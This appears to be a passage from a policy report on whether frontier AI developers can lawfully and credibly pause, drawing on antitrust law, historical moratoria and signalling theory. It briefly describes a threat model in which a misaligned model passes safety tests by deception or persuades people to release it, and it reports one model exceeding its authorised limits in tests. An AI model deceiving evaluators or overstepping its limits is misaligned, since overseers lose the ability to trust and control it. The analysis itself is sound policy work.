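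| Justice Department business review letter | States only whether the department currently intends to sue | No request about a pause known |
| Waiver for safety talks | May not cover the pause itself, or stop private lawsuits | Amodei requested it; the FTC chair was hostile |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | The President must initiate it for national defence | Felstead suggests studying it; no known use for an AI pause |
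| Exemption or softer treatment by statute | Needs Congress | Proposals only |
| Law requiring a pause | Needs Congress | None in force |

In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their guidelines, which had included "safety zones", such as one for collaborators with no more than 20% of a market between them. The leading AI developers would probably have been too large to qualify, so reviving the guidelines would not protect a pause. New guidelines would have to specify when an agreement to stop work falls under the rule of reason. aicentral reports in *The “Safety” Cartel* that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson called the withdrawal spiteful, so he may be willing to issue new ones.

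Ferguson is much less willing to grant an exemption. He said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an exemption and new regulations at the same time, because they may be trying to keep out challengers. The Justice Department was more open. Its antitrust head, Stanley Woodward, said on 17 September that the department was considering an update to its 2014 policy on cyber threats and would meet any frontier developer, but that none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By 7 October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026).

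That goes further than Amodei's original request for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which would let developers talk but not agree to stop training together. Customers could also still sue if the agencies granted a waiver, because only Congress can create a new exemption.

Congress could adapt an existing law instead. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government can limit their liability to actual rather than triple damages. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict the members' supply of products and most agreements that restrict their other research, so it would probably not cover a pause. Felstead proposes an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger and are transparent, temporary and open to review. Such an amendment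 would help developers more than the draft Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, which would only protect the sharing of safety information.

### What a company lawyer would advise

Today, a careful lawyer would probably tell a developer not to sign an agreement with its rivals to pause. The developer could still pause alone, but the lawyer would advise it to record its own reasons and to avoid announcing that it will keep pausing only if others join. This advice rules out the conditional pledges discussed earlier. The lawyer could accept an unconditional pause with a fixed minimum length, like Anthropic's delay to pre-training, because it doesn't require other developers to do anything.

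Developers could share warnings about attacks and dangerous model behaviour, and test one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. Lawyers should attend their meetings and keep prices, release dates and training schedules off the agenda. An evaluator may need the training schedules to verify a pause, but should not pass them to rivals. Smaller developers should be able to join the safety work on fair terms, because excluding them would support Ferguson's suspicion. Large customers that want to buy only from companies that pause should each decide separately, because a joint boycott could also break the law.

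Developers that still want a joint pause could ask the Justice Department to review a narrow proposal, perhaps a 30-day stop for joint repairs after an independent auditor finds a defined danger. The department might say that it has no present intention to sue, say that it would sue, or decline to say. Even a favourable answer would not bind a court or stop private lawsuits, and the department could later change its mind. But it would give the companies a far better idea of their risk. Their lawyers would insist on sending an unsigned draft, because signing it first would create the agreement that prosecutors might object to.

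## Voluntary moratoria in other technologies

Scientists and companies have agreed several times to stop work they thought dangerous or harmful. Some of these moratoria held for years, and one failed within months. Even a moratorium that holds can achieve little if people who never joined it continue the same work.

### Fission results in 1939

Early in 1939, physicists learned that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that if each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb would be possible. He feared that Germany would build one. In February he asked the other leading researchers, including Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, not to publish measurements of how many neutrons each split released.

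Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Joliot-Curie refused. His team wanted credit for its discovery and doubted that every other laboratory would withhold its results. The team reported in March that fission releases neutrons, and in April that each fission releases about three and a half neutrons. The Americans had asked a journal to hold their own papers, but then let it print them. Within days of the April report, physicists in Germany were writing to their government about uranium.

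A second attempt, in 1940, worked much better. War had begun in Europe, and American journals agreed to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. Fermi also withheld a measurement of graphite, a material that can slow neutrons in a reactor. His result could have corrected a faulty measurement by German physicists, who relied on scarce heavy water instead of graphite. However, in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing on fission and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

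### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, urged Berg to stop the experiment, and Mertz abandoned it. She was the first person to stop such work, and she did so alone.

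Because of the decision, Berg's group lost its lead and its claim to have been first to clone genes, as Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. In 1973 another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who were outside the group, to clone frog genes in bacteria, an experiment that seemed less hazardous. Berg didn't know about it until it was finished.

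By then many biologists were worried. On 26 July 1974, Berg and ten others published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), a letter in *Science* asking scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments. They also called for an international meeting early the next year.

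Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this can only mean that no breach became known. The meeting took place at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, seven months after the letter. About 150 scientists attended, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists decided, though not unanimously, that the research should resume under strict rules.

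The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued those rules in July 1976. They matched each type of experiment to a level of physical protection, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers. Riskier experiments also had to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. The NIH funded most of this research and could withhold money from anyone who ignored the rules.

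Experience soon showed that the dangers were minimal. The moratorium therefore probably didn't prevent a disaster, but it gave scientists time to agree on rules that reassured the public and that the NIH could relax as evidence accumulated.

### Bird flu experiments

In late 2011, two laboratories reported altering the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. In January 2012, the leaders of both teams and 37 colleagues agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, according to Epstein (2025) in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

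The pause on H5N1 avian flu transmission research lasted a year. It was meant to give people time "to find the best solutions", a goal that didn't specify when the researchers could resume. They kept extending the pause and declared it over in January 2013, saying that some countries had met the conditions for restarting and others were close. No signatory is known to have broken it.

*A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* notes that the US government had funded both projects. The government used the pause to write stricter funding rules. From February 2013, researchers who wanted money for such work had to show, among other things, that the virus could arise in nature and that no safer method would answer the question. But the pause began after the two teams had made their viruses, and both teams published their full methods while it was in force.

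The government imposed its own pause in October 2014, after safety lapses at its laboratories. It stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. An agency head could allow an exception only for work "urgently necessary" to protect public health or national security. The pause lasted until December 2017, when a new review system replaced it. Epstein notes that even the latest version of these policies covers only government-funded research. Extending them to private research would require new regulations or a new law, and frontier AI development is mostly private.

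### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, so that later generations inherit the change. CRISPR, a cheap and precise editing method, made this practical in the 2010s. In March 2015, two groups of scientists urged researchers not to attempt it in patients. That December, an international summit in Washington concluded that it would be irresponsible to use such editing to create a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed to it. The organisers set no date and named nobody to decide when these conditions had been met.

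In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the following year. Several American scientists had known of his plans but not made them public, perhaps partly because they had no obvious body to tell. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

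He Jiankui's 2018 announcement of the first gene-edited babies led to firmer proposals. In 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries urged governments to pledge to allow no gene-edited births for a fixed period, perhaps five years, but no international agreement followed. In May 2025, three organisations in the gene therapy field called for a ten-year moratorium. Later that year, the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to study embryo editing.

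No one else is known to have produced an edited baby, but the scientists' appeals are not the only reason. Many countries forbid heritable genome editing, and since late 2015 Congress has barred the US Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would involve it. A single scientist was able to break the voluntary norm, although the condemnation and prison sentence that followed have probably discouraged others.

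### Facial recognition for police

In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies withdrew facial recognition from American police within four days. IBM said it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its product, Rekognition, to give Congress time to write rules. Microsoft said it wouldn't sell to US police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights". Each company acted separately, which avoided problems under competition law.

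In 2021, Amazon indefinitely extended its moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its facial recognition software. Microsoft's condition for resuming sales to police was clear, but it depended on Congress, which had still not passed a law regulating facial recognition five years later. The companies gave up little money. The best-known police user of Rekognition, a sheriff's office in Oregon, had paid Amazon a few dollars a month.

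The three companies distanced themselves from a controversial product but had much less effect on how police used it. Specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI, which had collected billions of photographs from the internet, kept selling facial recognition to police forces. Amazon had not specified in its 2020 announcement whether "police" included the FBI, and in 2024 a Justice Department inventory listed an early-stage FBI project that used Rekognition. The project was not necessarily a breach of Amazon's promise, because Rekognition also analyses images without identifying faces.

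### Brazil's Soy Moratorium

The Soy Moratorium achieved more than any of the other corporate or scientific pledges described here. In 2006, after a Greenpeace campaign and threats of boycotts, the main soy traders in Brazil agreed not to buy soy grown on newly cleared land in the Amazon. The final version covered land cleared after July 2008. *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the signatories bought about 90% of the region's soy. The share of new soy fields in the Amazon that directly replaced forest fell from nearly a third before the pact to almost none afterwards.

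Measuring the pact's effect is difficult because the government tightened its own rules at about the same time. But according to UC Santa Barbara, the government's rules covered a larger area than the pact, which gave the economist Robert Heilmayr and his colleagues land for comparison. They estimated that the pact saved 18,000 square kilometres of forest in its first ten years, reducing deforestation in areas at risk from soy by 35%.

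The estimate has critics. *Estudo opõe ruralistas e ambientalistas no STF* (Barros, 2026) describes a study, backed by soy growers and disputed by academics, that found no reduction. Rausch and colleagues acknowledge evidence that some clearing may have moved to other regions, such as the Cerrado savanna, whereas Heilmayr's team found no sign of this. Some deforestation could have moved elsewhere without cancelling out a gain this large. Two of the 2026 article's writers also work for WWF-Brazil and Greenpeace, which defended the pact in court.

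The traders gave up little by joining the pact. Farmers could plant soy on at least 9.7 million hectares of already cleared land, and the Amazon's soy area more than tripled under the pact. The traders also shared one system for checking individual farms, so each company knew that its rivals faced the same test. Rausch and colleagues found no consistent difference between the prices farmers received inside the pact's area and the prices they received nearby.

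Farmers' groups still objected that the pact was stricter than the law, which lets landowners in the Amazon clear up to 20% of their property. They and their allies in Congress complained to CADE, Brazil's competition authority, that competing buyers were running a collective boycott. In August 2025 CADE opened proceedings against two trade associations and about 30 companies. Swissinfo's *Sustainable soy* reports that CADE also ordered the group behind the pact to stop auditing soy purchases and publishing reports, and to remove its documents from the internet. A federal court suspended the order a few days later, and in November a Supreme Court judge halted the whole case.

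The competition case had not broken up the soy moratorium, but a tax law did. From 1 January 2026, Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy-producing state, withdrew tax benefits from companies that applied stricter environmental standards than the law required. Within days, the main trade association and many of its members were leaving the pact, and about two thirds of the participating companies were no longer listed on its website, according to Reuters' *Major Brazilian grain traders quit Amazon conservation pact* (2026). By July the website listed no companies, according to Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026). Rausch and colleagues expect the collapse to cause about 1.4 million hectares of additional deforestation over ten years, give or take half that amount.

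On 12 August 2026 the Supreme Court sided with the traders and ruled that the pact was constitutional, but it also upheld the state laws that penalised companies for joining. AP's *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy* (2026) reports that the decision is unlikely to revive the pact. On 7 October CADE permanently closed its case on the court's instructions, without deciding whether the pact had broken competition law, according to Lefosse Advogados' *Soy Moratorium* (2026). As with the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, political pressure had broken up the pact before any court ruled on its legality.

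### What the lasting moratoria had in common

Moratoria seem most likely to hold when few actors need to agree, when a funder or buyer can punish anyone who violates the moratorium, and when participants give up little by stopping. A short duration and a clear test for restarting should also help. The table compares the six cases on these points.

| Moratorium | Did it hold? | Actors | Who had leverage | Planned end | Commercial or scientific cost |
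|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy, 1939 | No | A few laboratories | Nobody | None | Credit for a major discovery |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Yes, as far as is known | Specialist laboratories in many countries | Mainly one funder, the NIH | A meeting early the next year | Months of delay |
| Bird flu, 2012–13 | Yes, as far as is known | 39 researchers | The US government, as funder | 60 days, then extended | A year of delay |
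| Heritable genome editing, since 2015 | Mostly, with one known breach | Many laboratories and clinics | Governments, through the law | None | Small so far |
| Facial recognition, since 2020 | Largely, among three companies | Three of many sellers | Nobody, since police wanted the product | One year for Amazon, a federal law for Microsoft | Small |
| Amazon soy, 2006–2026 | Largely, for nearly 20 years | About 30 companies | Large customers | None after 2016 | Small until the tax law |

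The Soy Moratorium doesn't fit this list. It involved about 30 companies and lasted nearly 20 years. In 2016 the parties agreed to continue it until wider forest governance was good enough, which is a vague test. It held because customers insisted on it and traders lost little by complying. When the tax law raised the cost of complying, the pact collapsed within months. A short term and a clear end test therefore seem to matter less than cost and customers' leverage, at least while complying costs little.

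The 1939 attempt is an exception in the other direction, because it failed even though very few laboratories could make the measurements. One refusal was enough to end the agreement, since a published result is available to everyone. The number of actors matters less than whether the agreement can work without one of them. The soy pact could work without a few buyers because they bought only a tenth of the crop. A joint AI pause would be more like the fission case if one developer outside it could build a dangerous model and release its weights.

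Berg and his colleagues didn't specify how safe recombinant DNA experiments had to be before work could resume, but they asked for a meeting within months at which scientists would have to decide whether to resume. The bird flu researchers had an end date but no comparable meeting scheduled for it, so they extended their pause. AI developers that cannot yet write a precise safety test could at least name who will decide whether to resume, and on what day.

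Six cases can't show which of five factors matters most, especially as several tend to occur together. These are also the cases people remember, so success may look more common than it is. Researchers may have quietly agreed to stop other work and then resumed it, and most appeals for a moratorium probably never lead to one, as with the 2023 open letter on AI. The biggest difference from AI is that the scientists in these cases mostly competed for credit, while frontier developers compete for revenue.

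### The race to clone insulin

The 1974 gene-splicing moratorium gives some idea of how restraint fares when money is at stake. Cohen and Boyer both signed the letter proposing it, but that November, while it was in force, Stanford University applied for a patent on their methods. This broke no promise, since the signatories had agreed only to defer certain experiments, but it meant that the university was preparing to profit from the technology before scientists had decided how to use it safely.

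In 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech, which competed with academic groups in California and Massachusetts to clone the human insulin gene. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the NIH rules by cloning the rat insulin gene with a type of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified for use. Yi reports that they discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the clones before eventually destroying them. The university investigated only after rumours spread. An observer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory then wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

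The rules required a laboratory with the highest level of protection for cloning natural human DNA, because the fragments might contain unknown and dangerous genes. Genentech's partners legally avoided this requirement by building an insulin gene from chemicals. In 1978 they used it to make insulin in bacteria before their competitors did. The method also avoided the hazard, since they knew exactly what the artificial gene contained.

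An AI pause could have a similar effect if it stopped a specific danger but allowed safer alternatives. For example, developers who agreed not to train models whose reasoning nobody could follow would still have a commercial reason to build powerful models whose reasoning people could check.

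## Norms against releasing stronger models first

The scientists and companies behind those moratoria announced what they were giving up. Some AI developers have relied on a looser, unwritten rule that a company may build a very strong model but should not release one stronger than its rivals already offer. A developer that follows the rule can study powerful models and sell competitive ones without giving its rivals a stronger model to match.

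Under an unwritten norm against releasing stronger models first, a company holds a model back until a rival releases an equal one. An ordinary safety hold ends when the developer finishes its tests or safeguards, whatever its rivals have done. Most well-known holds since 2019 were safety holds, so they are weak evidence that developers follow the norm.

### How a release speeds up rivals

A release can speed up a race by earning revenue that funds the next model, attracting investment, giving rivals something to copy, or proving that something is possible.

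The revenue at stake is large. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. If revenue grows tenfold a year, a company four months behind on the same curve earns less than half as much at any given time, since 10^(4/12) is about 2.15. This shows why a developer would hurry to release a model, but it doesn't prove that one company's release made another hurry.

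The best evidence on how a release affects investment comes from ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. In an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, Amodei said that three years of expected growth and excitement "came rushing in" when ChatGPT appeared. Microsoft announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February.

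A rule against releasing stronger models would probably have allowed the release of ChatGPT, which did the most to start the race among AI developers, because ChatGPT was not much more capable than existing models. OpenAI already sold developers access to similar models, and Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, that it had not released to the public. With ChatGPT, OpenAI mainly made the technology free and easy to use.

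Rivals can also train their own models on a released model's answers, a method called distillation, or use the model in their research. In March 2023, Stanford researchers used 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model to turn a small Meta model into a passable assistant for less than $600. Later research found that cheap copies like this picked up the original's style more than its ability. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from summer 2026, favours early release but calls faster AI research by others "plausibly the biggest downside" of releasing a model.

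A release also shows competitors which ideas work. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasoned at length before answering, but kept most of the method secret. Four months later the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, with similar benchmark scores. DeepSeek may have been close already, so the timing alone can't show how much o1 helped. A company can also learn what is possible from an announcement or a rumour, and a rule about releases doesn't prevent that.

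### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of plausible prose. It withheld the full version because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. Amodei led the research team that built GPT-2, as Tech Trenches notes. OpenAI released larger and larger versions over nine months, from 124 million parameters in February to 1.5 billion in November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

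OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 to prevent misuse, not to keep pace with a competitor. The delay gave researchers time to study possible misuse, but OpenAI had published enough about the model for others to build their own. In August 2019, two computer science graduates released a replica of the full model, which they said cost about $50,000 in cloud computing.

Anthropic's handling of its first chatbot is much closer to the unwritten rule. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) reports that Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic began to deploy Claude once "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had narrowed. It launched Claude publicly in March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT.

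Anthropic gave up the chance to be first, but OpenAI started the race within months by releasing ChatGPT. Journalists later reported that OpenAI had hurried the release partly because its leaders had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If so, Claude put pressure on a rival even while unreleased. Holding Claude back may have delayed the race by a few months, but nobody can tell what would have happened if Anthropic had released it in the summer of 2022.

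### The Claude 3 dispute

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3. The launch announcement, quoted in *Anthropic AI made the right call*, claimed that the largest version, Opus, "outperforms its peers on most of the common evaluation benchmarks". Critics accused the company of breaking an assurance that it would not advance the frontier.

Anthropic had made no such promise in public. In March 2022, in the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, Dario Amodei said that the company shouldn't be "racing ahead" or trying to build much bigger models than others. He wanted it to do safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". He was describing an intention, and it concerned building models rather than releasing them.

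A year later, Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish its research on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". The same document describes the decision to hold back the first Claude but doesn't commit Anthropic to doing the same with later models.

The stronger assurances were private. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Amodei gave Dustin Moskovitz the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and was an early investor in Anthropic. The phrase describes what Moskovitz understood, and no published record shows exactly what Amodei told him.

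Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, reported a similar impression from a conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. He understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but release only the second-best and wait for someone else to go first. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* recalled an employee saying that the company wanted to be near the front but "not at the actual front". However, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger said that he never had this impression before he joined, and had understood the strategy as thinking carefully about each release.

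The release of Claude 3 therefore broke no known public commitment. But Moskovitz and Gwern both came away believing in a fairly specific rule, so the story can't be dismissed as rumour. Amodei may have described a plan that they took for a promise, or he may have promised more than he later admitted, and there isn't enough evidence to tell which.

It is also debatable whether Claude 3 "meaningfully" advanced the frontier. It did much better than the original GPT-4 on a test of graduate-level science questions, but its lead on many other tests was small. Defenders pointed out that a November 2023 version of GPT-4 did even better. Anthropic could have ended the confusion by publishing its policy, but *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* criticizes the company for not clarifying its commitments even after the dispute.

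Amodei now argues openly, in his November 2026 essay, that a leading company can do more to pull others towards safer practices, though he accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but he doesn't propose that it stay behind its rivals.

### Models held back in 2026

Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026. On 7 April it published a 244-page report on the model but did not release the model to the public, because it was so good at hacking. According to *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic instead gave selected technology partners access through Project Glasswing, so that they could strengthen their defences before others had similar models. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access on the day of the announcement.

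Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back until June. That was a real loss, but the delay was meant to prevent misuse. Anthropic also advertised what the model could do, so rivals knew what to aim for even though they couldn't buy the model.

*Beware delaying public deployment* reports that the US government also used export controls that year to delay Anthropic's Claude Fable, and restricted the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI had moved on to the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by early December.

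Competitors kept releasing models in the meantime. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon eight days later, with restricted access at first. Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. Three weeks later, Amodei wrote that holding models back had led to "costly delays", according to the Scripps News article *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic's pause on general releases depends on its misuse safeguards, not on what its rivals release, so the pause could end with Anthropic releasing a model far ahead of theirs.

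None of these companies is known to have held a model back to avoid rushing a competitor, or because a competitor had held one back. The delays in 2026 show that developers will sometimes postpone a release for safety, but not that they share a norm of doing so.

### What the rule can achieve

A company can adopt the rule today without a contract, an inspector or a vote. The rule also creates little legal risk as long as each company follows it independently, because a developer that waits for a rival's release isn't inviting that rival to hold back.

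However, if every developer followed the rule, the best public model would never improve. So it works only as a policy for one cautious company among less cautious ones, and even then it slows the public frontier only when that company would otherwise have released a stronger model first.

Developers would also disagree about what "stronger" means. One model may be better at programming and another at biology, and a cheaper model may win more customers than a slightly more capable one. Small improvements also add up. If two companies alternate releases and each model scores 5% higher than the last on an agreed measure, ten releases raise the score by 63%, though each company can say that it only matched its rival.

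The Claude 3 dispute shows how easily a company can abandon an unwritten rule. Outsiders could cite only recollections of private conversations as evidence against Anthropic. To make its commitment credible, a developer could publish the tests it would use, the margin it would allow and a promise to give notice before changing the policy. Journalists and employees could then check the commitment, though the developer would lose some flexibility.

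Internal use is a more serious gap in these norms. In 2022 a chatbot could do little to help build its successor, so keeping it from customers removed most of its effect on the pace of AI. That was no longer true by 2026, when Anthropic used Mythos internally for six weeks before announcing it. Mathur reports that Amodei's proposed law would let regulators block internal deployment as well as commercial release.

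### The case for releasing early

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that holding models back can make AI more dangerous. If a company uses a misaligned model to automate its research, that model may shape the goals of its successors. By the time the company considers releasing a successor capable of taking over, it may be too late to intervene, because the successor might pass its safety tests by deception or persuade people to release it. Safety efforts should therefore focus on the earlier internal use.

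Delaying release also hides progress from people who might respond to it. Lawmakers and the public see only older models, outside researchers have weaker ones to study, and only a few company employees can use the strongest ones. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, a four-month delay would cover about eight months of progress at the old pace, or between five and 12 months across METR's full range. The next public release could then be a sudden jump in capability.

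The post accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, since defenders can fix weaknesses before attackers have the same model. It considers a policy of never pushing the public frontier, so that defenders always have better models than attackers. But it says this would be expensive and take discipline, and that a later jump in public capabilities could leave society less prepared than steady releases would have. It considers the long-term effect of delay on misuse likely, but not certain, to be bad.

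The post's argument is strongest for a model that can speed up AI research but adds little to the danger of an attack. It is weaker for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because early access might cause the disaster that public awareness is supposed to prevent. Giving the model to selected partners is a compromise, but according to the post, this would probably miss most of the benefits of a full release.

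The post recommends against delaying release unless the developer also slows development and internal use. For models close to automating AI research, it would have companies release them to the public before using them to build successors. That would reverse the unwritten rule of 2022, under which the company could use its best model while everyone else waited.

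## Judging whether a developer's call for slowing is sincere

When critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word over Claude 3, they could cite little except remembered conversations. By the autumn of 2026, the heads of all the best-known American developers had publicly commented on slowing down. A rival deciding whether to match a pause must judge which of these statements predict what a company will do. On 12 September David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own, before any government acted. If they refused, he wrote in a post quoted by Berkowitz, people would recognise their appeals as "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that suit the companies. Both companies slowed some of their work that autumn, but a company can have several reasons for doing so.

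### When cheap talk is informative

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can hold the speaker to it. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled a speaker who knows something the listener doesn't, and a listener who acts on what the speaker says. They showed that cheap talk can still be informative if the two want partly the same outcome.

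Suppose a developer knows how long its industry needs to pause, while the government that will set the length knows only that anything from 0 to 12 months is equally likely. The government wants the right length, but the developer wants a pause one month shorter because delay reduces its sales. If the government believed whatever number the developer gave, the developer would always understate the length by a month, so exact numbers aren't credible.

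A vaguer statement can be credible. If the developer says only "short" or "long", the government can order a four-month pause for "short" and a ten-month pause for "long", and the developer has no reason to lie. It says "short" when the pause needed is under eight months and "long" when it is over eight. A developer that knows eight months are needed would like seven, which is as far from four as from ten, so either statement suits it equally well. In this example, the developer can credibly distinguish at most two grades of need. If it wanted a pause three or more months shorter than needed, the government could learn nothing from its statements.

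Vagueness is therefore not proof of bad faith. "We need to pace the frontier" may be the most that a company with mixed motives can credibly say. Listeners also learn more from a statement that goes against the speaker's known preferences. Altman wrote on 30 November that limiting superintelligence "is not a natural position for me to be excited about", according to NDTV Profit. Because he has long favoured speed, this is some evidence of concern. But a developer's interests can change, and a developer that falls behind would gain if the leaders slowed down.

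Promises are harder to interpret than information. In the assurance game described earlier, a developer that intends to pause wants its rivals to pause too. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out that a player who intends to defect may also want the others to cooperate. Both kinds of developer would then say "we will pause if you do", so rivals could not tell them apart by that statement.

### Costly signals

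Michael Spence asked in 1973 how employers can pick out able applicants when everyone claims to be able. A degree can identify them even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that able students can earn it with less effort than others. The effort must be small enough that a degree is worthwhile for able students but not for the rest.

To apply this to AI with invented figures, suppose that a reputation for care is worth $2 billion to a developer. A six-week delay costs a careless developer $3 billion but a careful one only $1 billion, because the careful one needed some of that time for safety work anyway. Only the careful developer delays, so outsiders can tell the two apart. But if the reputation becomes worth $4 billion, both delay, and outsiders learn nothing. Whether a delay is informative therefore depends as much on the reward for looking careful as on the cost of delaying.

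In a 1997 article on how governments convince one another that they are willing to fight, the political scientist James Fearon separated two kinds of costly signal. One is a sunk cost, such as the expense of moving troops to a border, which can't be recovered whatever happens next. The other is tying one's own hands, where a leader loses little now but would lose a lot by backing down later, for example because voters would punish a broken promise.

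Anthropic's delay to pre-training mostly shows that the company cared enough to give up six weeks. It doesn't prevent the company from racing afterwards. The deposits suggested earlier for a joint pause would constrain what developers do later, because a signatory would lose its money by leaving early. A public promise also constrains a company, but only if outsiders can detect a breach and penalize the company for it.

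### What the leaders have said

Company leaders had talked about slowing down long before September 2026. In March 2023, Elon Musk signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause on the largest training runs, shortly after incorporating his AI company, xAI. Felstead notes that the letter attracted tens of thousands of signatures but no laboratory paused. In May 2023, Altman and two colleagues suggested in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that developers might collectively agree to limit how fast the frontier advances each year.

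The table lists the main statements and their conditions. Hassabis was answering a question at the World Economic Forum in January, and ETV Bharat reported Zuckerberg's position in September.

| Date | Speaker | Statement | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Musk and other signatories | "Immediately pause for at least 6 months" | All laboratories, with governments to step in if they didn't act quickly |
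| May 2023 | Altman and colleagues | Growth in capability "limited to a certain rate per year" | Collective agreement, backed by a new organisation |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | Thought he would support a pause | Every other company and country also pauses |
| 4 June 2026 | Anthropic | "We expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" | Others at or near the frontier do so verifiably |
| July 2026 | 1,171 employees of AI companies | Asked for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" | US government support for an international effort |
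| 18 August 2026 | Altman | OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime" | Until the field coordinates |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei | "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" | Evaluators at once; common limits only with other companies |
| 12 September 2026 | Musk | "Dario is right" | None |
| 12 September 2026 | Altman | "We need to pace the frontier" | None |
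| 12 September 2026 | Hassabis | "The direction is correct" | "The details need working through" |
| 15 September 2026 | Zuckerberg | Implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary | None |
| 30 November 2026 | Amodei | "We would stop" | If he no longer believed that AI could be built safely |
| 30 November 2026 | Altman and Brockman | "Would rather never build superintelligence" | If building it meant giving up human control |

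Two of the four leaders who spoke on 12 September made a specific commitment. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, and Altman then did the same for OpenAI. Musk and Hassabis only endorsed the essay. Amodei also set an upper limit on any slowdown among democracies, writing that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed by more than their lead.

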